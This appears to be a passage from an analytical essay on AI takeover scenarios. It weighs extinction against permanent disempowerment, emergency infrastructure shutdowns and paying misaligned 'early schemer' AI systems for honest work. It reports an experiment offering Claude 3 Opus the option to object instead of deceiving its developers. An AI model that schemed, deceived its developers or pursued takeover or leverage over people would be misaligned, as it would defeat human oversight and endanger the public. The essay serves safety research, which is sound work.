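Trying to improve the chance of recovery can be worthwhile even when Q is low, because raising Q by ten percentage points removes one point of risk whether Q starts at 80% or at 10%. A low Q does strengthen the case for prevention, since each catastrophe avoided is then more likely to have been permanent. But dismissing recovery requires believing that nothing anyone does could raise Q. That may be true of a completed takeover by a superintelligence, though it is much less plausible for a pandemic or a failed takeover.

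Research on losing control of AI has concentrated on prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found very little work on what to do once a system is operating outside human control, although *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had recommended emergency protocols.

Gruetzemacher separates cases in which people could regain control, though with extreme losses, from those in which they never could, and provides a response plan only for the first group. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening infrastructure and institutions in advance so that regaining control becomes possible. This is sensible prevention, but it provides no plan for cases in which people still lose control permanently. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that such cases would vary in severity and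 need not end in extinction. People might live for generations under AI systems they could not remove, and a plan to preserve their food supply, medical knowledge or local institutions could affect how well they lived.

Writing in Scientific American, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting chemicals that heat the planet and improving pandemic surveillance, because these measures would improve humanity's chances of survival with or without AI. A superintelligence might find a way around all three, but a weaker system, or a terrorist using one, might not.

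### Whether the distinction changes decisions

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that on typical worldviews it "probably shouldn't alter your actions much" whether a takeover kills 25% or 90% of people in expectation, or whether it has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. Either way, humanity would lose its power and the future would probably be much worse. Christiano thinks it matters whether the chance that everyone dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it makes little difference to his own priorities, because a world in which AI systems don't care much about humans looks bad for humans in any case.

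This is a strong argument when the aim is to prevent takeover. Suppose a project would lower the chance of takeover by one percentage point. If a takeover would kill an expected 25% of people, the project saves an expected 20 million lives. If it would kill 90%, the project saves 72 million. Both numbers are huge, and the disagreement would affect the decision only if the same money could save between 20 and 72 million lives another way. Measured by permanence, the project is worth the same on both estimates.

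The qualifier "typical worldviews" matters, however, because Greenblatt's argument assumes that disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction. For someone who thinks comfortable powerlessness would reduce the future's value by only 1%, a takeover with a 10% chance of extinction reduces that value by about 11% in expectation, while one with a 90% chance reduces it by about 90%. This person should care roughly eight times as much about preventing the second takeover as the first.

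**Emergency and recovery planning.** The distinction matters more when the remedy would itself kill people. Gruetzemacher's framework allows governments to shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity in the most extreme incidents, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent an existential outcome. Suppose a shutdown would kill 5% of humanity and cut the chance of takeover from 20% to 10%.

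| Expected share killed by a takeover | Deaths the shutdown prevents, as a share of humanity | Deaths it causes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% (Greenblatt's estimate) | 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 5% |

An official who counted deaths would order the shutdown if a takeover killed everyone and refuse if it killed a quarter of people. On Greenblatt's estimate, the official would be indifferent. An official who cared only about permanent loss might order the shutdown in all three cases, provided the shutdown did not itself cause an irreversible collapse.

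In his notes, Greenblatt also makes an exception for measures that could reduce deaths even if they did not stop AI systems from taking over in the long run, for example by limiting the damage from earlier failed attempts. Someone who believes that every takeover kills everyone would see less reason to fund such measures.

Some researchers propose offering a misaligned AI system money or computing power in return for honest work or for evidence of its own misbehaviour. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that a system able to attempt a takeover but unsure of winning might prefer a deal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* adds that such deals could help prevent takeover attempts by later, more dangerous systems.

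How much people should offer AI systems in a deal depends on how much of the future's value they expect a takeover to destroy. Suppose that a deal would halve a 20% chance of takeover but give AI systems a tenth of all future resources, which would then be worth nothing to humans. If a takeover would destroy all of the future's value, the deal would raise the expected value of the future from 80% to 81% of its maximum. If a takeover would destroy only half, the deal would lower the expected value from 90% to 86%. People who treated every takeover as extinction would therefore accept the deal even in the second case, when they should refuse it.

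Some precautions make sense only if an AI takeover would not always lead to human extinction. People might offer a system something now in return for a promise to spare them if it ever gained power. Developers might also try to train out spite, or encourage a slight concern for human wishes, in case their main safety methods failed.

There is little evidence that deals with AI systems work. According to Transformer, Greenblatt and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving its developers, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted more than 75% of the time, but offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objection to Fish. AI systems have reason to distrust offers, because researchers often deceive them in tests. Nobody could verify in advance that a system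 would keep a promise to spare people after it had won.

Public warnings that everyone will die have to be accurate about the end state, because listeners may not share the speaker's priorities. Someone who worries most about their children's survival has good reason to care whether extinction has a 25% chance or is nearly certain, even if a philosopher concerned with the next billion years does not.

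Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book's title does not express complete certainty (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*). They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed. They argue that unlikely forms of survival should not distract people from the most likely outcome.

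The comparison is fair if survival is a miracle. If three in four people who drank the poison survived with severe disabilities, a friend should still shout a warning, but "You'll die!" would usually be false. The title is therefore reasonable shorthand for those who share its authors' confidence, but misleading when used by anyone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* was closer to Greenblatt's position and put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at more like 50% than 99%.

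In a separate online exchange about this messaging, a critic agreed that the difference hardly affects the case for stopping a takeover, but still thought people who say "everyone" should mean it. A defender of MIRI's wording replied that it was a prediction and not a slogan. He said that if MIRI came to expect AI to waste humanity's long-term future but leave people alive, it ought to change its message, even if the new message were less forceful.
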